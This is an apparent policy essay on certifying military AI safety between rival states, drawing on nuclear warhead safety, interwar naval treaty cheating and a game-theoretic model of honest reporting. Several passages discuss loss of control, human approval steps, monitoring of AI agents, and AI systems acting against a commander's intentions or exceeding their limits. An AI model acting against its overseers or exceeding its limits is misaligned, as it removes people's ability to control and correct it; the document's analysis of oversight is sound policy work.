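Ren and colleagues turned this idea into a measurement in *Safetywashing* (2024). They gave each of dozens of models a single score for general capability, based on common tests of knowledge and reasoning, and checked how closely it correlated with the models' scores on tests that researchers described as measuring safety. More capable models scored higher on many of these safety tests, including one of whether models repeat popular falsehoods. On a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models scored as less safe.

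A national authority that relied on the first sort of test would tend to certify its most capable models as its safest, without learning whether anyone had worked on safety. Ren and colleagues therefore define safety research as work towards goals that can be empirically separated from general capability. Under this definition, researchers have to demonstrate that separation for each safety measure.

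The definition may be too strict for loss of control. An AI system that understands its orders better is both safer and more capable, and an army would be foolish to reject the improvement because it adds capability. But a government that shares such research with a rival gives the rival a military advantage as well as a safety measure.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall et al., 2025) compares four areas of technical safety research by whether cooperation might advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a rival an opportunity to do harm. It concludes that methods for verifying AI systems and shared protocols may be suitable for cooperation. Cooperating on tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities is riskier, because the test questions themselves can reveal information that matters for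 national security.

Rivals can more easily share safety practices that leave a model unchanged than those that change it. A protocol for reporting accidents is easy to share because it describes what people should do, while a training method may improve any model a rival applies it to. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in EconoTimes, similarly expects the United States and China to start with limited technical exchanges that don't reveal sensitive details.

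### Agreements without a capability limit

Governments and companies have already accepted some safety practices without agreeing to cap capability. The widest such agreement is the Political Declaration on military AI. The United States published a revised version in November 2023, and more than fifty states have endorsed the Declaration, though neither China nor Russia has. It calls for testing, trained personnel and the ability to deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour, but it does not limit how capable a system may be.

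The original version of the Declaration also called on states to keep humans in control of all actions critical to decisions about using nuclear weapons. The November version dropped this provision but kept those on testing and deactivation, which suggests that governments find it easier to agree on those practices than on limits to what AI may do. However, the Declaration is not binding, creates no inspections, and leaves each state to decide what testing is "appropriate", so a state could endorse it without changing its practices.

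The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is even lighter. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general). Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of oversight:

- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and should ensure that it doesn't break into other systems.
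- An internal team checks that these controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
- An independent committee of the company's board oversees the whole arrangement and makes sure that the company fixes problems.

A company could do all of this and still build the most powerful model it can. The Accord runs to about a page without the signatures and creates no new legal requirements. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" while Amodei called it only "a start", and sums up the terms as pressing ahead and letting companies police themselves. The Accord applies to companies and not armed forces, so it is evidence that developers will promise audits, but not that armed forces will.

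The United States and China agreed that same month to set up a hotline for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House's announcement of a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" and a nearly identical Chinese text that calls the technology AI. The two governments also agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they planned a separate memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries.

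The US proposal to China for an AI incident alert system did not require either government to limit its AI. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the US kept its chip export controls out of the proposal, so it could offer to warn China about dangerous accidents while still trying to slow China's AI progress. The two governments could separate safety from the contest over capability, at least politically.

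The commitment has little substance because the published statements omit nearly everything a duty officer would need to know. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report. By mid-November the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes. Christopher LaRoche warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

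A later understanding between the United States and China comes closer to restraint. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He said this had "nothing to do with competition", and the Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips four days earlier. But neither side has explained how the agreement will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

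If "major" covers only decisions such as launching an invasion, both armies would give up almost no capability under the agreement, because political leaders would want to make those decisions themselves. If "major" covers every missile an air-defence battery fires, both armies would have to give up speed they have spent years trying to gain.

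## Have armed forces accepted safety that costs them performance?

The weapons armed forces have built are better evidence of how much performance they will give up for safety than the declarations their governments have signed. Nuclear weapons have the longest record, because designers have weighed safety against power for decades and Congress has published some of the arguments.

### The explosive the W88 went without

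A nuclear warhead contains ordinary explosive packed around a core, or *pit*, of plutonium. When the explosive detonates as intended, it squeezes the pit until a nuclear chain reaction starts. If a crash or fire sets off the explosive, the blast can scatter plutonium over the surrounding area or, in the worst case, cause a nuclear explosion.

In 1979 the United States introduced warheads with *insensitive high explosive*, which is much harder to set off than the conventional kind. A panel of three physicists led by Sidney Drell compared the two in the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990).

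| | Conventional explosive | Insensitive explosive |
|---|---|---|
| Impact speed that detonates it | About 100 mph | 1,200–1,300 mph |
| Shock pressure that detonates it | About 20 kilobars | About 90 kilobars |
| Energy per pound, relative to conventional | 1 | About 2/3 |

As the last row implies, a designer needs about one and a half times as much insensitive explosive by weight to release the same energy, and it takes up more room. An aircraft can usually carry the extra explosive, but a missile with several warheads has less weight and space to spare.

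In 1983 US officials chose conventional explosive for the W88, the warhead for the Navy's new Trident II submarine missile. The Navy wanted the missile to reach its maximum range with a full load of eight warheads. Using insensitive explosive would have meant a slightly smaller yield from each warhead, or perhaps 10% less range, or one fewer warhead per missile. A shorter range would have put fewer targets within reach or left the submarines a smaller area of ocean to hide in.

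The officials also thought there was almost no safety benefit, because the Navy handles its missiles at isolated bases and at sea. Drell's panel was less sure. The W88s sit in a ring around the missile's third-stage motor, and the propellant in that motor can detonate. A missile dropped during loading might set off the motor and then the warheads. The panel estimated that if one warhead's explosive detonated, plutonium could contaminate about 100 square kilometres, compared with about one square kilometre after a fire. A safer propellant would have reduced the missile's range by less than 4%.

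In 1978, the Senate Armed Services Committee "strongly recommended" that all future nuclear weapons use the insensitive explosive. But a 1983 agreement between the Defense and Energy departments let designers use conventional explosive where operational requirements made it necessary, so the insensitive kind was required only where the armed forces were willing to accept the loss of performance.

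By 1990, calculations on faster computers had shown that some warheads were more at risk of accidental nuclear detonation than designers had believed. The panel called for an immediate review of all missiles without the safer explosive. A plant shutdown had interrupted production of the W88, and the panel asked the government to decide whether to use the pause for a redesign. It also wanted independent "red teams" to challenge weapon designs. It wanted the Energy Department to chair the council that oversaw the weapons when safety was under discussion, because two of the council's three members came from the Defense Department.

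The United States never put the safer explosive in the W88. Developing safer replacements for the Minuteman and Trident warheads might have required 10 to 20 nuclear tests, and the country stopped testing in 1992. Los Alamos Study Group's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* concluded in the mid-1990s that the panel's concerns were mostly resolved, partly because the government had retired older weapons. When the United States began refurbishing the W88 in 2021, it replaced the ageing conventional explosive with new explosive of the same type.

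The Navy gave up no missile range to protect against an accident that its officers would probably never see. It may have been right about the risk, since no known accident with a W88 has scattered plutonium. But 36 years without such an accident shows only, with 95% confidence, that the chance is below about 8% a year.

### Safety that armed forces did accept

Another safety feature from the same period barely reduced performance. Enhanced nuclear detonation safety, or ENDS, puts barriers around the electrical parts that fire a warhead, so that stray current from a crash or lightning can't reach them. Power can enter only through two switches called strong links. One closes when it receives the operator's code, and the other closes when it detects the motion of a proper flight. If each switch has a one in a thousand chance of failing in an accident, and they fail independently, the chance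 that both fail is one in a million. A separate part, called the weak link, breaks early in a fire so that the warhead can't detonate normally.

The armed forces were slow to install ENDS, though the panel called it relatively simple and inexpensive. Sandia National Laboratory developed it in 1972, the first weapons with it entered service in 1977, and by 1990 only 52% of the stockpile had it. The improvement programme prioritised building new weapons over fixing old ones. Officials had raised concerns since 1974 about the SRAM-A, a short-range missile that lacked ENDS, but bombers stood on alert with the missile until June 1990. The Defense Department removed it only after the concerns became public.

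Armed forces have sometimes accepted a larger loss of performance. For years the US Air Force kept nuclear-armed bombers in the air so that a surprise attack couldn't destroy them on the ground. It ended these flights in 1968, after crashes in Spain and Greenland had scattered plutonium. The panel found that no US nuclear weapon had scattered plutonium since. The Air Force also used insensitive explosive in the W87, the warhead for its large MX missile, although the extra weight mattered on that missile too.

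In these cases the services gave up performance when they had some to spare or after an accident too serious to ignore. By 1968 the United States also had hundreds of missiles in silos and submarines, so it depended much less on airborne bombers. An army that relies on AI for an advantage it can't get elsewhere may be less willing to trade performance for safety, particularly if no serious accident has happened yet.

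### What the Pentagon requires of autonomous weapons

The main US rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The weapons must be tested realistically, and operators must be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. Senior officials must review an autonomous weapon before development and again before deployment, unless it is exempt, according to Army Recognition's *US DoD updates autonomy in weapons system directive*.

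The directive does not ban autonomous weapons. When it was released, an official said that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", Breaking Defense reported. One exemption from senior review covers operator-supervised weapons that defend a base or ship against sudden or massed attack. The Pentagon thus relaxed the rule for the weapons that would lose the most capability by waiting for approval.

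The Congressional Research Service (2026) reported in March that the directive was last updated in January 2023. On 5 June, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered a new version within 90 days and a review every year after. In late July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending. The deadline passed on 3 September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version. A foreign government that relied on a certificate of compliance with the directive would have to keep checking what the directive required.

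Trump's memorandum calls for AI that is reliable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. But it also orders agencies to make sure that no company or adversary can disable an AI system on which US forces depend.

Congress may put stricter requirements into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June. The bill would require that operators be able to supervise autonomous weapons and intervene or stop them. It would also set up a database of failures and near misses and forbid AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, so it evidently thought these requirements were compatible with a more capable force.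 The office that would test the weapons faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

### "Imperfect alignment"

The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, set out its AI strategy in a memorandum that Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 9 January. Hegseth describes military AI as a race in which speed wins, and tells the department that moving too slowly is more dangerous than "imperfect alignment". He doesn't define the phrase, but if he means it in the usual sense, he accepts that some systems may not behave as intended because he thinks delay is worse.

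Hegseth lists testing, evaluation and certification among the "blockers" that officials must eliminate, alongside slow contracting and hiring. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly may waive any requirement not set by statute. Directive 3000.09 is department policy rather than law, so the board could in principle waive parts of it. If Congress passed the Senate committee's version, the board could not waive that.

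The memorandum also calls for the latest AI models to reach military users within 30 days of their public release. That leaves little time to find rare failures. Even if a hundred drones each flew ten hours a day for 30 days without a dangerous failure, testers could be 95% confident only that such failures happen less than about once every 10,000 flight hours.

This calculation is somewhat unfair to Hegseth. The 30-day target covers commercial models that most staff will use for planning or office work, and a weapon that contained one would need its own tests. Some of the blockers are also unrelated to loss of control, such as long paperwork delays that don't improve safety. Soldiers who try a system early may find faults that a laboratory would miss. But the memorandum doesn't say which tests to keep, and it makes deployment speed the measure of the lead projects.

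The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on ten AI projects covered by the department's existing guidelines, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Six said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations. Four said the project's requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. The division that teaches staff about the principles had filled three of its ten posts. Ten projects out of more than 300 is a small sample, and some were at an early stage. Still, continuous monitoring takes little away from a weapon's performance, so a conflict between safety and capability probably doesn't explain its absence. As with ENDS, the department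 hadn't given the measure enough staff or attention.

The department has meanwhile found staff for other work. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on 2 December that the department was setting deadlines for a new command that Hegseth had proposed two months earlier.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In his memorandum, Hegseth also told the department to use models free from company policies that limit lawful military uses, and to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts within 180 days. This brought the department into conflict with Anthropic, whose Claude models it was already using.

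Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the appeals court's opinion. On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him three days to accept the new language.

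Amodei refused on 26 February to remove the limits. He objected to mass surveillance because it threatened democratic values, and to fully autonomous weapons because current AI systems were not reliable enough for them. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) also stressed that he wanted the United States to use AI to defeat its autocratic adversaries. The department had threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", or to invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to remove the limits. Amodei called the threats contradictory because one treated Claude as a danger and the other treated it as essential.

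Hegseth made the designation on 3 March, and three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the designation covered only customers' use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the department, and that Anthropic would go to court.

In August a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). But on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion of Claude by two votes to one, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The majority accepted the government's argument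 that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree to a rehearing. Neither ruling depended on whether Claude is reliable enough to control a weapon.

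### A safety practice or a lost capability?

Anthropic's limit on surveillance was based on ethical and legal objections, not on concern about loss of control. A model that obeyed its operators perfectly would be better at spying on Americans, so a certificate against loss of control would not address those objections.

The limit on autonomous weapons is different because an unreliable model that selects and attacks targets by itself could act against its commander's intentions before anyone could stop it. Anthropic's argument about reliability was therefore about safety, and because it concerned current systems, it might not apply to better ones. The department saw the clause as a supplier's restriction on lawful military operations. Both descriptions fit the clause, which left the model's abilities in place but did not permit their use in a weapon without human control.

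The clause's effect on capability depends on how reliable Claude was. If Claude would have made a poor autonomous weapon, the department lost little by agreeing not to build one that year. But a later model might have been good enough, and the department would then have needed Anthropic's consent to lift the limit, whereas it could have changed a setting in its own software overnight.

The department's response suggests that it cared more about who decided how Claude could be used than about using it in autonomous weapons immediately. Amodei said Claude was extensively deployed for work such as intelligence analysis. The department chose to remove it from that work rather than accept the two limits, although it could turn to other suppliers. It may have agreed that current models were too unreliable for some weapons but still refused to let a company decide when they had become reliable enough.

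Unlike Anthropic, a national authority would belong to the same government as the army. The Pentagon might accept a limit from that authority that it rejects in a supplier's contract. But if the authority also promised other governments that the limit would stay, the army would again need consent from outside its own government to lift it.

### Britain and China

Britain faced the W88 question too, because it was building its own warhead for the Trident missile. In June 1991, members of the House of Lords asked the government what the Drell report meant for British weapons. The Earl of Arran replied for the government that the panel had not found US weapons unsafe and that all three of its members had testified that the stockpile was safe (Hansard, 1991). His answer left out the trade-off that the panel had described. A certificate that a system is safe could likewise be accurate but uninformative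 if it left out what the army had refused to change.

Analysts generally think Britain's Trident warhead also uses conventional explosive. But Britain fits its warheads after the missile is in the submarine, while the US Navy at the time loaded missiles with the warheads attached. The panel had pointed out that Britain's procedure removes the danger of a loading accident setting off the warheads. The procedure doesn't reduce the missile's range. An armed force that won't change a weapon may still be willing to change how its crews handle it.

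*Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), the British Ministry of Defence's policy on AI, rules out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". Like "appropriate" in the US directive, the phrase lets the armed forces decide how much human control each weapon needs.

China's government has gone further in public but may have given up even less. In a position paper for UN talks in April 2018, it listed five features of the autonomous weapons it considered unacceptable: they kill, operate without human control for an entire task, can't be stopped once started, attack indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Hardly any commander would want such a weapon. If a weapon must have all five features to count, an army could avoid the restriction by fitting an off-switch.

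In November 2024 Xi Jinping and President Joe Biden agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Their armed forces probably gave up little performance here too, since neither leader is likely to have wanted a machine to make that decision. There is little public evidence of whether the Chinese armed forces have ever delayed or weakened an AI system to make it easier to control, so we can't tell from China's statements how much performance it would give up for safety.

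### What a mutual agreement would change

Hegseth's memorandum shows what one administration wants while it believes it is in a race, not what the United States would accept if its rivals accepted the same limits. In his June memorandum, Trump accuses competitors of using military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". If he came to believe that they were exercising such oversight, he would have less reason to hurry. His reported agreement with Xi in November on human involvement in major military actions suggests that he doesn't reject every limit.

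Other American politicians also want different rules. The Senate committee's Republican majority accepted a text that largely followed a Democratic bill. Trump's memorandum replaced one from the Biden administration, and if a new president can discard a predecessor's safety policy, other governments have a reason to doubt that a certificate will outlast the government that issued it.

For the W88, an arms agreement limiting both sides' capability would have removed the military objection to the safer explosive. In 1990 the panel expected the START negotiations between the United States and the Soviet Union to leave each Trident missile with fewer warheads. The House Armed Services Committee report concluded that a redesigned missile carrying this lighter load and all the safety features could fly farther than the existing one. Nuclear Weapon Archive also describes the redesign as offering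 equal or better performance.

The United States and the Soviet Union signed START in 1991, and the US Navy later reduced the number of warheads on its missiles, but the W88 warhead kept its conventional explosive. A redesign would still have required money, time and nuclear tests, and the treaty did not require one. Governments that want a particular safety practice should therefore write it into the agreement instead of expecting armed forces to adopt it once it reduces military performance less.

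A mutual agreement on AI safety rules would reduce the disadvantage of following them only where that disadvantage depends on what the rival army does. If two armies both make their planning agents wait for an officer's approval, both plan more slowly and neither gains a lead. But an air-defence crew has to act before the missile arrives, and an approval rule delays it by the same number of seconds whether or not the rival's crews follow the same rule.

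## Would states misreport safety as they misreport restraint?

An agreement between two armies helps only if each government believes the other is keeping it. If both promise that their planning agents will wait for an officer's approval, the army that secretly skips the wait plans faster than its rival. Restraint declarations are unreliable because a government gains most by keeping a capability that its rivals give up, and so has a reason to declare restraint whether or not it has practised any. A safety certificate may create the same temptation, depending on how much the safety practice disadvantages the state that follows it.

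### Japan's 8,500-ton cruisers

Between the world wars, the main naval powers limited their fleets by treaty and largely relied on one another's reports of ship sizes. The Washington treaty of 1922 fixed the battleship tonnage of the United States, Britain and Japan in the ratio 5:5:3. It also limited smaller warships to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns. Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, accepted the smaller share because Japan could not outbuild the other two. He told colleagues it would be "to our advantage to keep them tied down" (Costlow 2022, *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary*).

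The London treaty of 1930 extended the limits to cruisers. It allowed Japan 12 heavy cruisers and 100,450 tons of light cruisers, whose guns could be no larger than 6.1 inches. Japanese planners thought they needed 70% of an enemy's strength to win in home waters, according to *Interwar Naval Diplomacy* (2019), an article on the naval history blog Naval Gazing. But Japan got little more than 60% of the American total in heavy cruisers, according to the U.S. Naval Institute.

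The navy tried to make up the difference with Mogami-class light cruisers. It wanted each to carry fifteen guns, reach 37 knots and survive hits from heavier ships, all on a declared displacement of 8,500 tons. Navypedia's *Mogami light / heavy cruisers*, a reference page for enthusiasts, traces how their actual displacement grew.

| | Standard displacement (tons) |
|---|---|
| Declared | 8,500 |
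| Design in 1931 | 9,500 |
| Strengthened design of 1936 | 11,200 |
| After rearming in 1939–40 | 12,000–12,400 |

The naval staff had 50,955 tons of light cruisers left to build by the end of 1936, when the treaty would expire. It planned six ships, four at 8,500 tons and two at 8,450. At 9,500 tons each, only five would have fitted within the limit, and at 11,200 tons only four. The false figure therefore allowed one or two extra cruisers.

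Some of the excess came from repairs. The designers had welded much of the hull to save weight, and it bent during trials. A typhoon then badly damaged the first two ships. The navy riveted the weak joints and added bulges to the sides for stability, which made the ships heavier and two knots slower. The steel that kept the hulls from breaking counted toward the tonnage limit, just as the computers that monitor an army's AI agents would count toward a limit on its total computing power. An army near such a limit would have a reason to skimp on monitoring.

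Japan had also planned for bigger guns from the start. The designers made the 6.1-inch guns easy to replace with 8-inch ones, a latent capability that the navy used in 1939 and 1940. The treaty had expired by then, so the change broke no rule.

Foreign governments could not easily check the declared displacement. Standard displacement excluded fuel and reserve boiler water, and no ship was ever in that condition, as Naval Gazing (2018) points out. Even so, when naval intelligence told the Royal Navy's chief ship designer the announced figure in 1935, he replied that the Japanese must be building their ships out of cardboard or lying. But Japan had already given notice that it would leave the Washington treaty, so it had little to fear from an accusation.

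A government that catches a rival understating its strength may then overestimate it. The Division of Naval Intelligence's *Mogami Class* (1942), an American recognition sheet, lists the ships' displacement as 8,500 tons "official" and 14,000 tons "estimated". The estimate was well above their standard displacement, even after rearming, though below their weight with full fuel tanks.

The naval treaties still did some good, because a state that cheats has to keep its lie believable, which restricts how far it can exceed the agreed limits. Naval Gazing concedes that Japan, Italy and Germany cheated extensively, but argues that an opponent would rather face a 12,000-ton cruiser declared as 10,000 tons than an openly built 20,000-ton cruiser with bigger guns.

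### When honesty pays

A simple model shows when a government would lie about safety. Suppose a state has told its neighbours that its army follows a safety practice. Whether the army really follows it depends on six quantities:

- *p0* is the chance of a disaster in a given period without the practice.
- *p1* is the chance of a disaster with it.
- *L* is the state's own loss if the disaster happens.
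- *k* is the safety cost, including any military advantage given up.
- *q* is the chance that other governments detect a false certificate.
- *F* is the loss that they then impose on the state.

L, k and F need a common unit, such as billions of dollars. A state that follows the practice expects to lose k + p1L. A state that fakes it expects to lose p0L + qF. Honesty is therefore at least as good for the state when

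(p0 − p1)L + qF ≥ k

The benefit of holding a certificate doesn't affect the comparison, because a state that cheats also receives it. F should include any part of that benefit the state would lose if caught.

Suppose p0 is 4%, p1 is 1%, L is 100, and nobody inspects, so qF is zero. The practice reduces the state's expected loss from disaster by (0.04 − 0.01) × 100 = 3. If adopting it sets the state back by 1, the state is still 2 better off, so it adopts the practice and reports this honestly. If adopting it sets the state back by 8, the state would be 5 worse off, so it fakes the practice unless the expected punishment, qF, reaches 5. Other governments could reach that level with a punishment of 10 if they catch half of all cheats. If they catch only one in twenty, the punishment has to be 100, which is as bad as the disaster.

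For a traditional arms limit, the first term is usually close to zero. Giving up a cruiser does little to protect a country from its own navy, so the country has a reason to be honest only if qF is at least k. A safety practice also protects the state that adopts it. But if an approval rule has a disadvantage of 8 and a benefit of 3 for an air-defence force, the government is equally tempted to lie whether it calls the rule a safety practice or a restraint.

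The temptation also depends on whose losses the government counts and what it believes about the risk. In the example, L covers only the state's own loss. Suppose the disaster would do another 300 of damage to its neighbours.

| The government's view | Expected benefit of the practice | Practice costing 1 | Practice costing 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts only its own loss | 3 | Honest | Faked unless qF reaches 5 |
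| Counts its neighbours' losses too | 12 | Honest | Honest |
| Counts only its own loss and thinks both risks are a tenth as large | 0.3 | Faked unless qF reaches 0.7 | Faked unless qF reaches 7.7 |
| Thinks the practice doesn't work | 0 | Faked unless qF reaches 1 | Faked unless qF reaches 8 |

A government's doubt about the risk damages honest safety reporting more than its selfishness does. Even a selfish government will adopt a safety practice that requires little sacrifice if it believes in the risk, but a government that doesn't believe in the risk may fake even that. Neighbours who want honest certificates therefore have a reason to share evidence of danger with a rival, even if the rival cares nothing for their safety.

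A certificate that covers several practices can hide which of them the state follows. Suppose one practice costs 1 and saves 2, and another costs 7 and saves 1. A state that nobody inspects would adopt the first and fake the second. If its national authority certified them separately, neighbours could reasonably trust the first certificate and would know to question the second.

The burden of a safety measure also changes over time. An approval step might impose a burden of 1 during an exercise and 8 during an invasion, so a government that issued an honest certificate in January could have a strong reason by March to skip the step while leaving the certificate in place.

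A state can also refuse to sign. Let *R* be what it gains from having a certificate, for example because its rivals adopt the same practice in return. Following the practice that costs 8 is better than staying out only if 3 + *R* is at least 8. If *R* is 2, a heavy punishment for cheating will make the state stay out rather than adopt the practice, although its neighbours will then at least know not to rely on it.

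### Does faking safety hurt the faker?

The best reason to expect governments to be more honest about safety than about restraint is that a government that fakes a safety practice keeps the higher risk of disaster, which the term (p0 − p1)L measures. A government that secretly builds an extra cruiser gets the ship without that risk. But governments have misreported safety even when their own citizens were in the most danger.

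In 1983, tests at the Soviet Union's Ignalina nuclear plant showed that inserting the control rods, which should slow the reaction, could briefly speed it up. More than a dozen Soviet reactors had the same basic design. The authorities neither fixed the flaw in time nor properly warned the operators, and in April 1986 it contributed to the explosion at Chernobyl. That August, Soviet officials told the IAEA that the operators were mainly to blame. In 1992, after new information had come out, the agency's advisers put much more of the blame on the design. The Soviet authorities had been unwilling to pay for changes while the danger seemed remote, but after the accident they modified the other reactors, which then needed more highly enriched fuel.

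A state that fakes restraint can also hurt itself, because a secret programme gets no outside scrutiny. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its programme. In 1979, a military plant in Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores that killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and the government did not admit the military's role until 1992.

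A certificate can also be false when the government that issues it is honest. In 2014 the US Air Force discovered that dozens of officers who controlled nuclear missiles in Montana had cheated on monthly knowledge tests. The passing score was 90%, but their commanders treated perfect scores as a condition of promotion, so the officers had a reason to cheat even though they did not want the missiles to be less safe.

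For officers like these, k is the damage an honest report would do to their careers this year, and L is a disaster that will probably never happen while they serve. An army might have the same trouble with its AI crews. A crew required to record every override of an approval step may record fewer than it made, and the national authority would pass on the false figure in good faith. Protecting crews who report their own mistakes lowers k for them and burdens the army much less than slowing down its weapons.

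### Who would punish a false certificate?

The other term in the model, qF, is zero if nobody punishes cheats, however easy they are to catch. The Versailles treaty of 1919 restricted Germany's navy and banned it from having submarines. Naval Gazing says that every German government broke the naval limits to some extent, and that Hitler began building submarines in 1935. Britain responded that year by agreeing to let Germany have a navy 35% the size of the British navy. In the model, q was close to 1 and F was negative.

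When governments punish violations, they usually do so by violating the rule themselves. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, consider the fear of such retaliation more important than whether an agreement is legally binding. They cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, in which violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other.

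Retaliation works less well for safety than for restraint. If a rival fakes a practice that costs 1 and saves 3, a government that drops the practice in response makes itself 2 worse off, so its threat to do so isn't believable. That hardly matters, since the rival had little reason to fake such a practice. If the practice costs 8 and saves 3, the threat is believable because the government would gain 5 by dropping it, but carrying it out leaves two armies with unsafe AI instead of one. The government would do better to threaten something else, such as ending a trade in chips.

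Accidents make punishment harder still. Lamberth and Scharre describe how Germany and Britain entered the Second World War avoiding attacks on each other's cities. In August 1940, German bombers flew off course and bombed central London by mistake. Britain then bombed Berlin, and Hitler began the Blitz, ending the restraint. Similarly, an AI agent that exceeds its limits by accident could look like an army deliberately breaking its promise.

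The model can include the chance, *f*, that other governments wrongly punish an honest state. Honest states then expect to lose fF, so punishment encourages compliance only to the extent that it falls more often on cheats, and the term qF becomes (q − f)F. If other governments catch half of all cheats but also punish a fifth of honest states, deterring a cheat who would gain 5 requires a punishment of nearly 17 instead of 10. Punishing accidents also gives honest states a reason to conceal them from neighbours who badly need to know.

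A punishment that is large enough to deter cheating today may not be large enough later. Patell and Guest discuss this problem in the case of a US promise not to use a decisive lead in AI to threaten other countries' survival. Damage to its reputation might deter the United States from breaking the promise now, but an aggressive government could pretend to accept the limit, wait until it had the lead, and then decide that the gain was worth the damage. The country's leaders may also be replaced or change their minds. Safety certificates could have the same problem as AI improves. The delay from an approval step might at first only hold up paperwork but later decide battles, and skipping the step could then be worth the punishment.

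Patell and Guest also doubt that American voters would punish leaders for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the United States seemed to benefit. Voters might be less forgiving of leaders who had hidden a danger to the voters themselves. At least in a democracy, that gives safety certificates some protection against misreporting that promises of restraint lack, but only if someone reveals the danger.

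### When both sides would rather wait

In the model so far, restraint has only been a loss to the state that practises it. With very powerful AI, restraint can also protect that state. In Carlsmith's race between two countries, for example, the risk of extinction is 50% if a country rushes first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes.

Whether the country would keep a promise to wait depends on how much it wants to win. Suppose it values a world it leads at 1, extinction at 0, and a world in which neither side rushed at *m*. If the rival waits, rushing is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 to the country and waiting is worth 0.9*m*. The country therefore prefers to wait if it considers a shared world more than about 56% as good as one it leads (*m* > 0.56), and it then has no reason to fake restraint, even if nobody can catch it.

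But if the rival rushes, the country does better to rush too. Carlsmith compares this to a stag hunt, a game in which each player prefers to cooperate if the other will, unlike a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better to cheat whatever the other does. A stag hunt can end with both players cooperating or with neither doing so, so governments that assume their rivals are cheating may bring about the race they fear.

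A certificate is useful here if it makes a country confident enough to wait, even if some doubt remains. Suppose that m is 0.8 and that a world led by the rival is worth 0.5. Let *b* be the chance that the rival is waiting, and assume that a country that rushes gets there first. Waiting is then worth 0.72*b* + 0.2(1 − *b*), while rushing is worth 0.5. The country should wait if *b* is above about 58%, so the certificate must be believable enough to raise *b* past that point.

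The example only works if both governments believe in the danger. Suppose one of them puts the chance of extinction at 10% if it rushes and 2% if neither does. With m still at 0.8, rushing is worth 0.90 to it and waiting only 0.78, so it would rush even if it were certain that its rival was waiting. Carlsmith acknowledges that a government with such beliefs might not want an agreement. It might still sign one to slow the other side down.

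His figures are also for extinction, and few failures of military AI are that serious. An army deciding whether to keep an approval step on its air defences may fear shooting down an airliner. That would be terrible, but it is much less likely than extinction to outweigh the advantage of firing faster.

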